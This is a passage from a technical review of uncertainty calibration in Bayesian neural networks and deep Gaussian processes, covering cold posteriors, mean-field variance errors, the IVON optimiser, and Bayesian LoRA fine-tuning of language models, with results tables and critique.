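| song | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.780 | 0.820 |

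Averaged over the 12 datasets, the sigma point model's log-likelihood was about 0.75 nats per test point higher than the deep Gaussian process's, while the average RMSE barely changed, from 0.236 to 0.231. On keggundirected and song, the central predictions got worse but the log-likelihood still improved a great deal. On five robotics datasets, the sigma point model gained 0.82 nats per output over the deep Gaussian process. PPGPR, with only one layer, had a better log-likelihood than the two-layer deep Gaussian process on 10 of the 12 datasets, so changing the objective improved the predictive distribution more than adding a layer did.

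The results don't include coverage, so we can only infer how much of the gain comes from better calibration. A second score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the outcome and is less sensitive to rare, surprising outcomes. It improved by about 10% on average, but on the song dataset it was worse than the deep Gaussian process's score (0.448 against 0.432, where lower is better).

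Jankowiak and colleagues also estimated the mixture directly with 32 random samples, accepting the bias. This version mostly did worse than the one using sigma points, and it had a higher RMSE than even single-layer models.

The drawback is that the model no longer has an approximate posterior. The KL term is just a penalty, the objective is not a lower bound on the evidence, and choices such as β and the layer width depend on held-out data. The variance v also no longer measures ignorance about the function. In the example of the two halves, v included 1.8 units of pure measurement noise in the better-scoring solution. A chemist who chose the next compounds to measure by their function variance would pick the noisiest ones. Every dataset also has at least 10,000 points, so the tests don't show how the method would behave on a few hundred compounds, where fitting the predictive density directly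 can overfit more easily.

### Cold posteriors

A more common departure from the bound is to reweight it. Tempering multiplies the KL term by a number λ, usually below one, which amounts to raising the likelihood to the power 1/λ. A cold posterior raises the whole posterior, prior included, to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below one. In the one-weight model from the section on fitting (prior N(0, 1), one observation of 2, noise variance 1), the two differ:

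| Distribution over the weight | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.09 |

Cooling shrinks the spread without changing the mean. Tempering counts the single observation ten times, so it shrinks the spread and also moves the mean towards the observation. Aitchison (2020) shows in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that, with Gaussian priors, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered one whose prior variance has been multiplied by T. Neither objective is a bound on the original evidence. In this example the maximum of the tempered objective is −1.22, well above the log evidence of −2.27.

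Researchers had used KL weights below one for years without much comment. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) collected examples from earlier variational papers, with weights from one half down to 10⁻⁵. In one sampling paper, the low temperature came from an implementation mistake. They then tested the effect of temperature using stochastic gradient sampling instead of a variational posterior. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network at temperature T = 1 predicted worse than the same network with ordinary training. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved once T fell below 1/10, and ECE also improved at lower temperatures. Averaging networks sampled at T = 10⁻⁴ still gave better results than a single ordinary network. On a set of film reviews, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2.

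If the prior, the likelihood and the sampling were all correct, T = 1 should be best on average. Wenzel and colleagues checked the sampler with several diagnostics. On synthetic data drawn from the prior, it agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1. They concluded that the sampling was accurate and questioned the value of a better approximation if the posterior itself predicts poorly.

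### Augmentation, curated labels and priors

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. The usual likelihood doesn't properly count the extra evidence from the altered copies of the images, and a low temperature can compensate. With augmentation switched off, the effect disappeared. At T = 1, the Bayesian network beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks on the same two tasks that Wenzel and colleagues had used. That is strong evidence against the claim that posteriors in deep networks are generally poor. Augmentation can't be the only cause, though, because *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work in which the effect persisted under a likelihood designed to account for augmentation.

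Aitchison's explanation is that benchmark datasets contain only clear-cut images. Suppose S people label each image independently, and only images they all agree on enter the dataset. If each person chooses "cat" with probability p, all S choose it with probability p^S. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the power S, which is tempering with λ = 1/S. In simulations with curated data, the best λ fell as S rose, though not exactly as 1/S.

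Two later tests used real images. In the first, on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each, the cold posterior effect was strong with one label per image and almost vanished with all 50. This supports the curation explanation less than it seems to, because fifty labels multiply the evidence from each image about fiftyfold. They therefore sharpen the posterior much as λ = 1/50 would, and further cooling would help little whatever the original cause. The second test compared 12,500 galaxy photographs on which volunteers agreed most with 12,500 chosen at random. Cooling cut the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set and by about 20% on the random one. Curation clearly strengthened the effect, but some of it remained without curation.

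The prior may also contribute to the cold posterior effect, since the usual independent Gaussian on every weight is chosen for convenience. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent explores using a network's uncertainty about the value of each action. Across five temperatures and 50 random seeds on a set of small video games, colder posteriors performed better, and the paper attributes this to misspecified priors. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* notes that priors fitted to part of the data reduced the effect in small models and increased it in large ones.

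### Too wide where the data lie

In all these explanations, the fault lies in the model. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that cooling can help even when the prior and the likelihood are both right, because treating the weights as independent Gaussians makes the error bars too wide at inputs that resemble the training data.

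Take a linear model with two weights, each with prior N(0, 1), and training inputs that always have x₁ = x₂. The data determine the sum of the weights and contain no information about their difference. Suppose the posterior precision matrix has 51 on its diagonal and 50 off it. The best independent Gaussians then have variance 1/51 each, and the predictive variances, leaving out the noise, are:

| Input | Exact posterior | Independent weights | Temperature that corrects it |
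|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.039 | 51 |

The overconfidence away from the data is the failure described in the section on independence. At (1, 1), by contrast, the variance is twice what it should be. Odgers and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression the average predictive variance over the training inputs is never smaller under independent weights than under the exact posterior.

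The excess variance grows with the number of weights. If the data carry the same total information about one direction among 1,024 weights, the exact variance at a unit-length input in that direction is 0.0099. Independent weights give 0.91, close to the prior's 1, and correcting this would take a temperature near 0.011. On UCI datasets with 500 bump-shaped features, the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below one for ordinary test points, but always higher for unfamiliar points and often above one. Tuning the temperature on ordinary validation data can therefore correct the error bars for similar compounds while making them worse for novel ones.

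A linear model keeps the correct predictive mean when the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent, but Coker and colleagues proved that a wide network can lose it. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, asked how much the KL term must be down-weighted to prevent this. They analysed linear networks with one hidden layer of width M and set the KL weight to λ = τ/M^c, with τ and c constant as M grows. The predictive mean leaves its prior value at c = 1/2 if τ is small enough, and for any larger c it equals the least-squares fit, with no pull towards the prior. The predictive variance stays at its prior value until c = 1 and vanishes for larger c.

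For a width of 10,000, getting the mean right takes a λ on the order of 0.01 and getting the variance right takes one on the order of 0.0001, so no schedule of this form recovers both. The proof covers only linear networks, but it shows that a single weight on the KL term can't in general restore the exact posterior's predictions.

### Which explanation fits?

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared possible causes of the cold posterior effect. They trained networks on three image datasets without data augmentation, using seven approximate methods and four families of prior (Gaussian and three with heavier tails), at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The prior family made almost no difference within any method, but the effect differed greatly between methods. It was pronounced for the two with independent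 Gaussian weights, varied for linearised Laplace, and was weak for those that train several networks together and push them apart.

Augmentation can't have produced the effect here, because none was used. Curated labels can't explain the differences between methods either, because every method used the same labels. That leaves the approximation as the main cause in this experiment, as Odgers and colleagues would predict. This doesn't settle the original puzzle, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use independent Gaussians. Weak sensitivity to temperature also doesn't prove accuracy, since a handful of networks near separate peaks might behave much like a deep ensemble at any temperature.

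The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is also limited, because they fixed the scale of each prior, ran three random seeds, and picked training settings by validation accuracy, which may not favour calibration. They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then choose the family of prior. The independent Gaussian methods did worst overall, even at their best temperatures.

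### Adding a calibration term

Another approach is to keep the lower bound and add a penalty for badly placed uncertainty, as Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) do in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* for networks with independent Gaussian weights that classify medical images.

Their penalty uses two quantities, the confidence in the predicted class and the entropy of the whole prediction. At a given confidence the entropy has a minimum, when all the remaining probability is on one other class, and a maximum, when it is spread evenly over the others. With three classes and a confidence of 0.9, the range is 0.325 to 0.394 nats. They set a confidence threshold of 0.9, and the penalty depends on which of four cases a training image falls into:

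- correct and above the threshold: the distance of the entropy from its minimum;
- correct and below the threshold: the distance of the confidence from 0.9;
- wrong and above the threshold: again the distance of the confidence from 0.9;
- wrong and below the threshold: the distance of the entropy from its maximum.

They scale each distance δ to between 0 and 1 and sum −log(1 − δ) over the images. This penalty has zero weight for the first few epochs, and is then weighted to keep it comparable in size to the other terms. After training, they also divide the network's scores by one of two fitted constants before converting them to probabilities, which sharpens confident predictions and softens the rest. These constants are also called temperatures, but they act on the outputs and do not change the posterior.

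On about 56,500 chest X-rays in three classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 95% to 97%. The share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 0.43 to 0.90. On 7,470 photographs of skin lesions, accuracy rose from 81% to 85% and that share from 0.79 to 0.84. On retinal images, training on a quarter of the data gave 76% accuracy with the penalty and 70% without. Training on the full data gave 81% and 80%, a difference of about four images in a test set of 367. All the experiments used a single random seed.

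It is less clear whether the penalty improves calibration in the ordinary sense, because Xu and colleagues report no ECE for the networks without it. The step after training lowered the ECE from 9.3 to 7.5 percentage points on the skin lesions but raised it from 0.56 to 1.00 on the X-rays, where ordinary scaling with one constant lowered it to 0.39. Xu and colleagues expected such divergence because they fit the two constants to their own target curve, not to the ECE.

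The problem is the target. With two classes, the minimum and maximum entropy are the same, so both entropy penalties vanish, and the total penalty is zero whenever every confidence equals 0.9. A model that was right 70% of the time could therefore bring the penalty to zero by assigning 90% confidence to every prediction, and only the likelihood in the bound would discourage this. The sigma point objective also abandons the bound, but its main term is a log-likelihood, which would penalise such a model.

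## How well calibrated are these models in tests, from small regressions to language models?

Maximising the lower bound does not guarantee calibrated predictions, so the predictions have to be checked against outcomes. For DSVI on small regressions, the main text of Salimbeni and Deisenroth's 2017 paper reports log-likelihoods, which depend on more than calibration, but does not report coverage. In 2026, *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* measured coverage on seven UCI datasets for both DSVI and its own method, OM-Path.

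### Coverage on small regressions

The table gives the percentage of test outcomes that fell inside DSVI's intervals at five stated levels, averaged over three random seeds with 64 samples per prediction. The last two columns give the average distance from the stated level, in percentage points.

| Dataset | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Average gap, DSVI | Average gap, OM-Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
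| yacht | 67.2 | 84.2 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| boston | 56.1 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 98.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| energy | 27.9 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| qsar | 53.0 | 79.9 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| concrete | 44.3 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| power | 38.4 | 79.1 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| protein | 27.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

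Every average gap is below 8 points, and the two methods never differ by more than half a point. The researchers conclude that both are well calibrated, but their claim that every measurement is within 8 points of its stated level is true only of the averages. On the energy and protein datasets, the 50% intervals contained 28% of outcomes.

On protein, about 57% of the outcomes lie between the edges of the 50% and 80% intervals, where a Gaussian would put 30%, so the errors cluster at around one predicted standard deviation. This would happen if the outcomes had two peaks and the model predicted a value between them, as in the earlier example of an assay run in two ways. The study built its intervals from a single Gaussian instead of the mixture, so they could not have shown two peaks.

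On the yacht dataset, the calibration problem is in the tails, with nearly 9% of outcomes falling outside the 99% intervals. Yacht has 308 data points, which makes it the closest in size to the chemist's dataset.

These figures also depend on a correction. Before computing the intervals, the researchers replaced each model's learned noise variance with the variance of the model's errors on the training data, minus the average function variance. This makes the total predictive variance match the training errors on average, so the wider intervals should be about right wherever test errors resemble training errors. On a dataset as small as yacht, a model tends to fit its training data more closely than new data, which makes this noise estimate too low. The table does not show calibration with the noise variance learned by maximising the bound, which is the one a user would normally get.

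The same study checked whether the width was right at each input, using 180 artificial points whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 in the middle of the input range and 0.93 at the edges. DSVI's predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.47 to 0.62 and was largest in the middle, where the noise was smallest (correlation with the true values −0.54). OM-Path's ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 and was largest at the edges (correlation 0.88), but it was about eight times too large in the middle.

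Poor optimisation seems a more natural explanation than DSVI's Gaussian posterior, which the researchers blame. The models in this test had a single layer, for which the best posterior is Gaussian, and the exact posterior would be widest at the edges, where the data were sparse. Neither model could represent noise that changes with the input.

Another test measured whether the uncertainty was useful for search. Thompson sampling with two-layer models selected 100 points at which to evaluate an unknown function, and the score was the distance between the best value found and the true optimum. On a function of six variables, random search ended 1.11 away, DSVI 0.48 and OM-Path 0.39, with a spread between seeds of 0.14 or more. On a function of 50 variables, all three methods ended between 20.6 and 20.7 away. With 100 variables, DSVI did slightly worse on average than random search.

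### Corrupted images

Image classifiers are usually tested on images from the same source as their training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes when the test images differ from the training images. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, at five intensities each, which made the images harder to recognize without changing the correct labels. They also gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

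They compared ordinary training with several remedies: Monte Carlo dropout, independent Gaussians on all the weights or only those of the last layer, an ensemble of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by one constant fitted to held-out data. On clean or mildly distorted images, all the methods had similarly low ECE. As the distortion grew, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method. Temperature scaling had calibrated the predictions well on held-out data, but its ECE rose sharply under distortion. Dropout tended to degrade less, and the ensemble had the best accuracy and, at the stronger distortions, the best ECE.

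An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters. These wider networks did no better under medium or strong distortion. Most of the ensemble's gain came from its first five members.

On MNIST digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, but it beat all the other methods by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. Most methods gave confident answers on images that were not digits. Ovadia and colleagues also tried scalable Gaussian processes but found them hard to train on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on a dataset of 37 million advertisements.

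### What the exact posterior does

Comparing approximations can't show whether a bad result comes from the approximation or from the posterior itself. In 2021, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* addressed this with HMC runs on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a smaller network for film reviews, using 512 of Google's specialised processors.

Sampling this way takes a lot of computation because each simulation must run until the particle's position no longer depends on its starting point. For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation a, the particle swings back and forth with period 2πa. After a quarter of a period, πa/2, its position depends only on the random push it received. The study used this length, setting a to the prior's standard deviation. With a prior standard deviation of 0.45 and steps of 0.00001, that comes to about 70,000 steps, each of which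 needs a gradient over the whole dataset. Longer steps would reduce the computation, but steps fifty times as long lowered the log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 from −0.33 to −0.90.

As an earlier section noted, this near-exact posterior beat ordinary training and deep ensembles on ordinary test images. It was also good at recognising images from unfamiliar classes, but it generalised surprisingly badly to corrupted images. This complicates a common explanation, which Xu and colleagues repeat in their paper on medical images, that variational networks become overconfident on unfamiliar data because the approximation shrinks the posterior and not because of Bayesian inference itself. The explanation may hold for unfamiliar classes, but on corrupted images even a perfect approximation would have the same weakness as the exact posterior.

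Exact inference could do worse here than ordinary training. Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The data contain no information about the weights attached to it, so these weights keep their prior distribution. If a corruption makes the pixel nonzero, each sampled network multiplies it by a different random weight. In an ordinary network, weight decay has pushed the same weights towards zero during training, so the pixel has almost no effect.

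The HMC study also measured how closely methods that need less computation matched HMC's predictions. Deep ensembles matched them more closely than standard variational inference did, and about as closely as a common form of stochastic gradient sampling. This weakens the case for treating ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian methods.

HMC is a reliable reference only to the extent that its chains converged. To check this, the study compared the variance of predictions pooled across chains with the average variance within a chain. The ratio should be near 1 if every chain explores the same range of predictions. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, although some individual weights had much larger ratios. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) tested the CIFAR-10 samples on corrupted images.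 The chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than the variation within a chain, and one of the three chains was less robust than the others to every corruption. The chains therefore agreed less well on corrupted images, where a reference would be most useful.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests mostly agree with the 2019 ranking. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and followed the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy, calibration and separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. Monte Carlo dropout improved on a single network and used fewer resources than an ensemble, but under the strongest image corruption its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 57.8%. Its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.251, and its NLL rose from 0.21 to 2.05, close to the 2.30 that results from giving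 all ten classes equal probability.

*VIKING* (2025) compares a variational posterior that allows correlations between all the weights with an ensemble of five networks and with stochastic gradient sampling, at a similar compute budget. The ensemble predicted best, but VIKING had better calibration scores. The ensemble reused the settings that had worked best for a single network, so tuning it separately might improve its calibration.

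*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) shows that ensembles also have a blind spot. Its networks estimate the effect of a treatment from artificial data, so the true effect is known. The paper measures the rank correlation between the predicted variance and the actual error, which is high when the model is most uncertain where it is most wrong.

| Change between training and test data | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five |
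|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Where data were scarce, the five networks learned different functions, and their disagreement tracked the error closely. Elsewhere they probably converged to nearly the same function, and their disagreement carried almost no information about the remaining error. Dropout's variance tracked the error less closely than the networks' disagreement under strong change but was more dependable overall. Its intervals were still miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.10 under strong change and 0.13 under mild change.

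Variants of dropout give smaller gains. Müller and colleagues tested their method, which drops whole blocks of layers, on object detectors and found slightly better calibration than with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout.

Deep Gaussian processes rarely appear in these image comparisons. When the OM-Path study fitted them to features from a trained image network, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.29 for both DSVI and OM-Path, from a single short run of each. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.095 for DSVI and 0.097 for OM-Path.

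### Learning a variance at the cost of Adam

Mean-field variational training used to be slow and hard to scale. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes most of the extra computation in training. Mohan and Scaife (2025) describe its update rules in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*.

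An earlier section showed that the best variance for a weight is set by the curvature of the loss, and IVON estimates this curvature from gradients it already has. It draws w = μ + σε, computes the gradient g of the average loss at w, and forms

ĥ = g (w − μ)/σ².

Near μ, the gradient is roughly a constant plus the curvature times (w − μ). Multiplying it by (w − μ) and averaging removes the constant and leaves the curvature times σ², so dividing by σ² gives the curvature. In the one-weight model, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the earlier draws of ε = 0.5 and −1 gave gradients of −1.5 and −3. The curvature estimates are therefore −0.75 and 3, which average 1.125, compared with a true curvature of 1.

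A single estimate is too noisy to use directly, so IVON keeps a running average h for each weight. With N data points, weight decay δ (the prior precision divided by N) and step sizes α and ρ, the updates are:

h ← h + ρ(ĥ − h) + ½ρ²(ĥ − h)²/(h + δ)
μ ← μ − α(g + δμ)/(h + δ)
σ² = 1/[N(h + δ)].

In the one-weight model, N, h and δ are all 1, so σ² = 0.5, the exact posterior variance.

The last term in the update for h keeps the variance positive. Without it, an estimate such as −0.75 could make h + δ negative. If r = ρ(ĥ − h)/(h + δ), the update multiplies h + δ by 1 + r + r²/2 = ½[1 + (1 + r)²]. This factor is at least one half, so even a very bad estimate can at most halve the precision in a single step.

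Adam, the standard optimiser, also keeps two running averages per weight and divides each step by a quantity computed from one of them. IVON therefore needs about as much memory as Adam and one backward pass per step. Wieczorek and colleagues, summarising the 2024 results, say that IVON matches the accuracy of a common Adam variant with nearly the same training computation, and that it gives better predictive uncertainty than Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG.

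Mohan and Scaife used IVON to sort images of radio galaxies into two types. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that uses predictive entropy instead of confidence. Replacing N, the number of training images, with 10N or 100N in the formula for σ² gives a cold posterior.

| Method | Test error | Calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.2% | 14.8 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.9% | 12.8 | 40 minutes |
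| IVON, 10N | 3.1% | 8.4 | 25 minutes |
| IVON, 100N | 3.4% | 12.2 | 25 minutes |

The spread between runs was 4 points for the 8.4 and 6 points for the 12.8, so the results only suggest that IVON is better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop. The best setting was 10N, so the cold posterior effect persisted. HMC had the worst calibration in the table but detected changed data most reliably. IVON easily flagged optical images of galaxies as unfamiliar, but it did not reliably detect that radio images came from a different telescope. Bayes by Backprop was better at detecting the change of telescope.

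Chen has since used IVON to fine-tune the audio model, and Wieczorek and colleagues tested their single-pass method on networks trained with it. Their image results also allow a comparison with temperature scaling. As before, "share answered" is measured at an error rate of at most 1%.

| Task | Prediction | Accuracy | ECE (points) | NLL | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mean weights | 77.2% | 3.5 | 0.89 | 23.7% |
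| ImageNet | Mean weights, temperature scaling | 77.2% | 1.3 | 0.88 | 23.5% |
| ImageNet | 4 samples | 76.9% | 1.6 | 0.89 | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean weights | 87.2% | 4.6 | 0.49 | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean weights, temperature scaling | 87.2% | 2.8 | 0.47 | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 samples | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.46 | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean weights | 79.9% | 6.9 | 0.63 | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean weights, temperature scaling | 79.9% | 1.1 | 0.58 | 27.7% |
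| CIFAR-10 | 4 samples | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.61 | 25.2% |

On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, which fits a single constant on held-out images, did at least as well as four samples on every measure and took a quarter of the prediction time. On CIFAR-100, where the network was a large transformer, sampling did better on every measure. The test images in all three datasets resemble the held-out images, which favours temperature scaling.

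### A distribution over a language model's adapter

Language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training but tend to become overconfident when someone fine-tunes them on a small dataset, according to Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*. Most fine-tuning now uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns only a correction

ΔW = (α/r) B A,

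where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 9, the two factors have 73,728 entries, against 16.8 million in W. A variational posterior over these factors is far smaller than one over the whole model.

Lin and colleagues shrink the problem further by giving each factor its own 9 × 9 matrix U, which plays the role of inducing values in a Gaussian process. Each training step draws U from a Gaussian and passes it through a normalising flow, an invertible function that makes its distribution more flexible. The step then uses learned matrices to map the result to the mean of A or B, and adds Gaussian noise scaled by a learned number λ. Finally, it multiplies the two factors, adds the product to the frozen weights and runs the batch.

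The objective is a lower bound with two KL terms. One compares the distribution of U with its prior. The other covers the added noise and has the closed form

(D/2)(λ² − 1 − 2 log λ),

where D is the number of entries in all the A and B matrices. It is zero when λ = 1. Ordinary LoRA is the limit in which U has a single value and λ goes to zero, but there this term becomes infinite, just as the KL term did for dropout's point masses.

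They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, most of them about common sense or school science. WinoGrande-S and WinoGrande-M are the same task with small and medium training sets. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. Laplace is a version of the curvature-based method described earlier. BLoB, from 2024, learns an independent Gaussian for each adapter weight.

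| Benchmark | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayes by Backprop | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande-M | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 26.2 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
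| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The headline improvement of 84% is the drop in ECE from 30.8 to 4.9 on WinoGrande-S, where Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE. It tied with BLoB for the lowest on WinoGrande-M. On each of the other four benchmarks, at least one other method did better, and on ARC-Challenge that method was plain temperature scaling. Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, but never led BLoB by more than two points.

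Its NLL was the best on four benchmarks, by 0.02 or less. On WinoGrande-S its NLL was 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 a model would get by always giving the two options equal probability. A few extremely confident wrong answers could explain a poor NLL alongside a low ECE.

The Bayes by Backprop baseline did little better than guessing on the same benchmark, with 56.5% accuracy against 50% for chance. The standard deviation across seeds was nearly 8 points, so at least one run probably learned almost nothing. Independent Gaussians can do better than this. BLoB also uses them and reached 69.1%, and Bayes by Backprop beat ordinary LoRA on ARC-Challenge, 68.1% to 64.9%.

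Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which moves a tenth of each target's probability away from the right answer. This discourages overconfidence by itself, so the posterior may not be the only reason for the good calibration.

They then took models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested them on unrelated subjects from a general knowledge exam. The table again gives ECE in percentage points.

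| Method | OpenBookQA | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 5.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 3.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

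Bayesian-LoRA did best on three of the four new subjects, but its ECE there was two to four times its ECE on OpenBookQA. Temperature scaling also got worse, but it still halved the calibration error of ordinary LoRA in most subjects and beat BLoB on engineering and law. The last-layer Laplace method did well on OpenBookQA, but on the new subjects it was at most four points better than ordinary LoRA, and on engineering it was slightly worse. All the methods answered only 36% to 51% of the new questions correctly. Equal probabilities on four options would give an NLL of 1.39, while ordinary LoRA scored between 1.9 and 2.2 and Bayesian-LoRA between 1.2 and 1.4. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering the model's confidence on questions it couldn't answer reliably.

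The method also improved calibration in larger models. On competition mathematics problems, it cut the ECE of a 14-billion-weight model from 12.2 to 5.8 points and that of a 30-billion-weight model from 9.0 to 6.3, with accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. These figures measure calibration on the written chain of reasoning, not on the final answer. On ordinary encyclopaedia text, ordinary LoRA was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.48 points, compared with 1.41 for Bayesian-LoRA with two samples.

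*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) puts the randomness into a language model's units instead of its weights. It replaces one part of each block in a tiny transformer with units that sample their own outputs. Trained on 2,000 examples, the model had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.060 for an otherwise identical ordinary network, and a lower NLL. With about 18,000 training examples, the deepest of its three random layers returned almost exactly to the prior. In one run the second layer did too, and that run predicted slightly better than one in which the second layer stayed active. This resembles the pruned units described earlier. The models are too small to show what would happen at a useful scale.

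### Whether the gain is worth the cost

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from July 2026, says that variational networks have twice the parameters, need a lot of computation, concentrate the posterior on one peak and do worse than ensembles when the data change. It describes adjusting a network's probabilities after training as a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation. Wieczorek and colleagues write that variational methods struggled for years on modern architectures, so ensembles, dropout and SWAG became the usual choices. The language model results support part of this criticism, since temperature scaling removed more than half of ordinary LoRA's ECE on four of the six benchmarks without any change to training.

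Defenders reply that Bayesian training no longer has to take much more computation. IVON takes about as much as Adam, and Lin and colleagues measured 1.23 times the training time of ordinary LoRA for their method and 1.11 times for BLoB, against 4.19 times for Bayes by Backprop. Their method needs 9% more trainable parameters. Defenders also argue that the simple rival, one constant fitted to familiar data, cannot be right for unfamiliar data. According to the survey, such adjustments do get worse when the data change, and they carry no information about epistemic uncertainty.

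Slow prediction is a more serious drawback. With four samples, Bayesian-LoRA takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary LoRA to answer, and BLoB takes 6.3 times as long. Using only the posterior mean removes the delay, but also the averaging over samples. A three-member ensemble takes 3 times as long as ordinary LoRA, slightly longer than Bayesian-LoRA and less than half as long as BLoB. Training the members one after another would need no more memory than training a single model, and each member would add only about 4.5 million adapter weights to store. Lin and colleagues object that ensembles triple the memory needed for training, which would be prohibitive for a model with 30 billion weights, but this is true only if all the members train at once. Their main accuracy and calibration comparison has eight rivals, including an ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run, but it leaves out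 deep ensembles, the method that led most of the image tests.
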